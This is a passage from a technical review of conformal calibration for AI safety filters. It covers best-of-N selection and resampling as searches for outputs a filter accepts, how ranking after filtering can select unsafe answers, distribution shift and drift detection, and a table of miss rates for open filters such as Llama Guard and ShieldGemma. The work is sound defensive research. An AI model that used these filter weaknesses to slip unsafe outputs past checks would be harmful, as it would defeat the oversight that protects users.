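In *BOKBO*, Singh, Happi and colleagues (2026) confuse the same two quantities in their theorem, but they calibrate their safety filter on outputs that best-of-N has already selected. Their simulated robot draws eight candidate movements, and a verifier picks the best. A separate model then predicts whether that movement would exert too much force, and the robot does nothing if the prediction is too high. Because the calibration examples are also movements the verifier picked, they already reflect any preference it has for unsafe ones.

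Calibrating a filter on single draws does not guarantee that its limit will hold when the system selects from many draws. In the experiment of Wachi and colleagues, a developer who measured 9.1% at one draw might have promised a limit of 10%. At 256 draws, the system would have exceeded that limit with the same prompts, generator and filter. Developers therefore have to calibrate the filter on outputs selected with the same number of draws and reward model as the product, and recalibrate it if either changes.

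It also matters whether the system filters before or after ranking (a point not taken from these papers). The formula for conformal risk control assumes that a stricter threshold never increases harm. This holds when the system checks only the selected output, as in *BOKBO*, but it can fail when the system filters first and ranks afterwards. Suppose a safe answer has a filter score of 0.96 and a reward of 9, and an unsafe one has a filter score of 0.97 and a reward of 7. With a threshold of 0.95, both pass, and the system selects the safe answer because its reward is higher. With a threshold of 0.965, only the unsafe answer passes, so the system selects it.

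A developer can avoid the problem by testing each setting separately and correcting for the number of tests. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) searches for instructions for a language model that acts as a filter, aiming to let through as many harmless requests as possible with a certified limit on missed attacks. This search faces a similar difficulty, because instructions have no natural order from lenient to strict. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) instead calibrates a parameter that directly controls the agent's policy, so the guarantee accounts for the effects of optimization.

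Selection can also occur while an answer is being written. In *C-SafeGen* (2026), a safety model checks the answer claim by claim, and the system goes back and resamples any claim the model flags. Resampling until a claim passes is also a search for outputs the filter accepts, so the calibration data should come from the complete procedure, including the resampling.

### What calibration can deliver

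In *BOKBO*, calibration lowered the share of executed movements with a violation from 8.6% to 3.1%, while the robot still carried out 80% of its choices. An ordinary threshold chosen on held-out data, without any guarantee, gave a violation rate of 3.4% with 79% of choices carried out. The labelled data and the violation model therefore accounted for most of the reduction, and the conformal correction added little safety. Over ten separate deployments with a target of 5%, violation rates ranged from 1.2% to 7.1%, which shows how much an individual calibration can differ from the average.

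Limiting one kind of error usually increases the other. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) calibrated classifiers that screen email for threats such as phishing to limit false alarms. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier, false alarms fell from 4.0% to 0.8% of legitimate messages, but missed threats rose from 6.2% to 12.5%. A safety filter calibrated to miss fewer harmful answers would reject more harmless ones.

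Very strict limits also require many labelled violations. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) points out that with $n$ labelled violations, a conformal filter blocks everything if the limit is below about $1/(n+1)$. A limit of 1% therefore requires at least 99 violations, and a limit of 0.1% requires at least 999. Developers may struggle to find that many examples of a rare and serious harm.

An overall limit can hide poor performance on particular harms. *BOKBO* used one threshold for ten tasks and stayed within the target on 71% of data splits for the worst task, which involved a ketchup bottle. With a separate threshold for each task, the worst task's figure was 93%. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) applies the same remedy to agents that call software tools, giving each type of field its own limit. For example, text from an untrusted web page may reasonably influence the body of an email but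 should never determine its recipient.

Developers also need to check which quantity a guarantee limits. *MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes its method as enforcing several safety constraints, but those constraints limit the cost of interventions such as refusals. The method minimizes the cost of the answers that pass, without setting a fixed limit on it.

A safety guarantee is only as reliable as the labels used to establish it. The acceptance test in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* certifies a model using the method's own learned cost model. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) is closer to human judgment because it calibrates on annotations that grade each answer's harm from 0 to 3. Its 3,552 examples are deliberately difficult, since the more helpful answer in each pair is also the less safe one. A threshold fitted to them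 would not have a known error rate on ordinary conversations.

### When deployment differs from calibration

Conformal guarantees require exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new case with any calibration case would not change the probabilities. A conformal threshold is essentially a count of past errors, which predicts future errors only if future cases are of the same kind. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that *SAFER* would need changes to control risk under a shift in the data. Such a shift is likely for safety filters because users change how they write and some search for requests that the filter misses.

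*Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that curated collections of harmless prompts can differ substantially from real chatbot traffic. Even without hostile users, a filter threshold set on one may therefore produce far more or fewer false alarms in use than intended.

A developer can in principle correct for a known shift by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new data. The correct weight is the example's probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, estimated these weights from the classifiers' internal representations. The estimation failed for three of the four classifiers because the representations have so many dimensions that a simple model could separate old and new data perfectly. Every calibration example then received the same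 minimum weight, which amounts to no correction.

Compressing the representations to 32 dimensions increased how often the method's set of possible labels contained the right one, by 33 percentage points for Llama Guard and 20.5 for ShieldGemma. Leong measured this for only one kind of shift, a change over time, and presents the correction as a heuristic without a guarantee.

Monitoring can at least show when a guarantee may no longer hold. Leong's detector compares recent filter scores with a stored reference sample. It detected 86.8% of the artificial shifts, after about 40 inputs on average. Most of these shifts were easy to detect because they replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones. On mixed traffic like a real product's, false alarms became 5.4 times as frequent unless the developer recalibrated the detector on such traffic.

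Another approach drops the assumption of exchangeability and adjusts the threshold as outcomes come in. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on conformal decision theory, which guarantees a limit on long-run risk without assumptions about the data. This guarantee still allows bad periods if better ones offset them. The approach also requires finding out afterwards whether each decision did harm, which is difficult when the harm occurs outside the conversation.

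### Error rates of open safety filters

*Safety-Flag* (2026) tested four of the safety filters that developers can download and put in front of their own models. It also tested general-purpose language models as filters on the same labelled items. The last column of the table shows the contamination, the unsafe share of the answers that pass, for a model that gives unsafe answers 10% of the time. These figures were calculated from the paper's measured rates and do not appear in the paper.

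| Filter | False alarms | Missed harm | Contamination if 10% of answers are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 3.9% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 5.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 1.4% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 2.2% |
| General-purpose models (average) | 32.9% | 18.2% | 2.9% |

The two filters with the fewest false alarms missed the most harm, so part of the difference between filters comes from their choice of threshold. Llama Guard's miss rate may not apply to Wachi and colleagues' experiment, because that experiment required a safety score of 0.95, while *Safety-Flag* used each filter's standard interface. Some filters also had an advantage because their training data included some of the test sets.

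Contamination, the share of unsafe answers among those that pass the filter, depends as much on the generator as on the filter. With the same error rates for Llama Guard, contamination is about 0.4% when 1% of a model's answers are unsafe, and about 27% on prompts where half are. A developer who uses such a filter before ranking many answers therefore needs to measure the unsafe share separately for the prompts on which the model most often gives unsafe answers.
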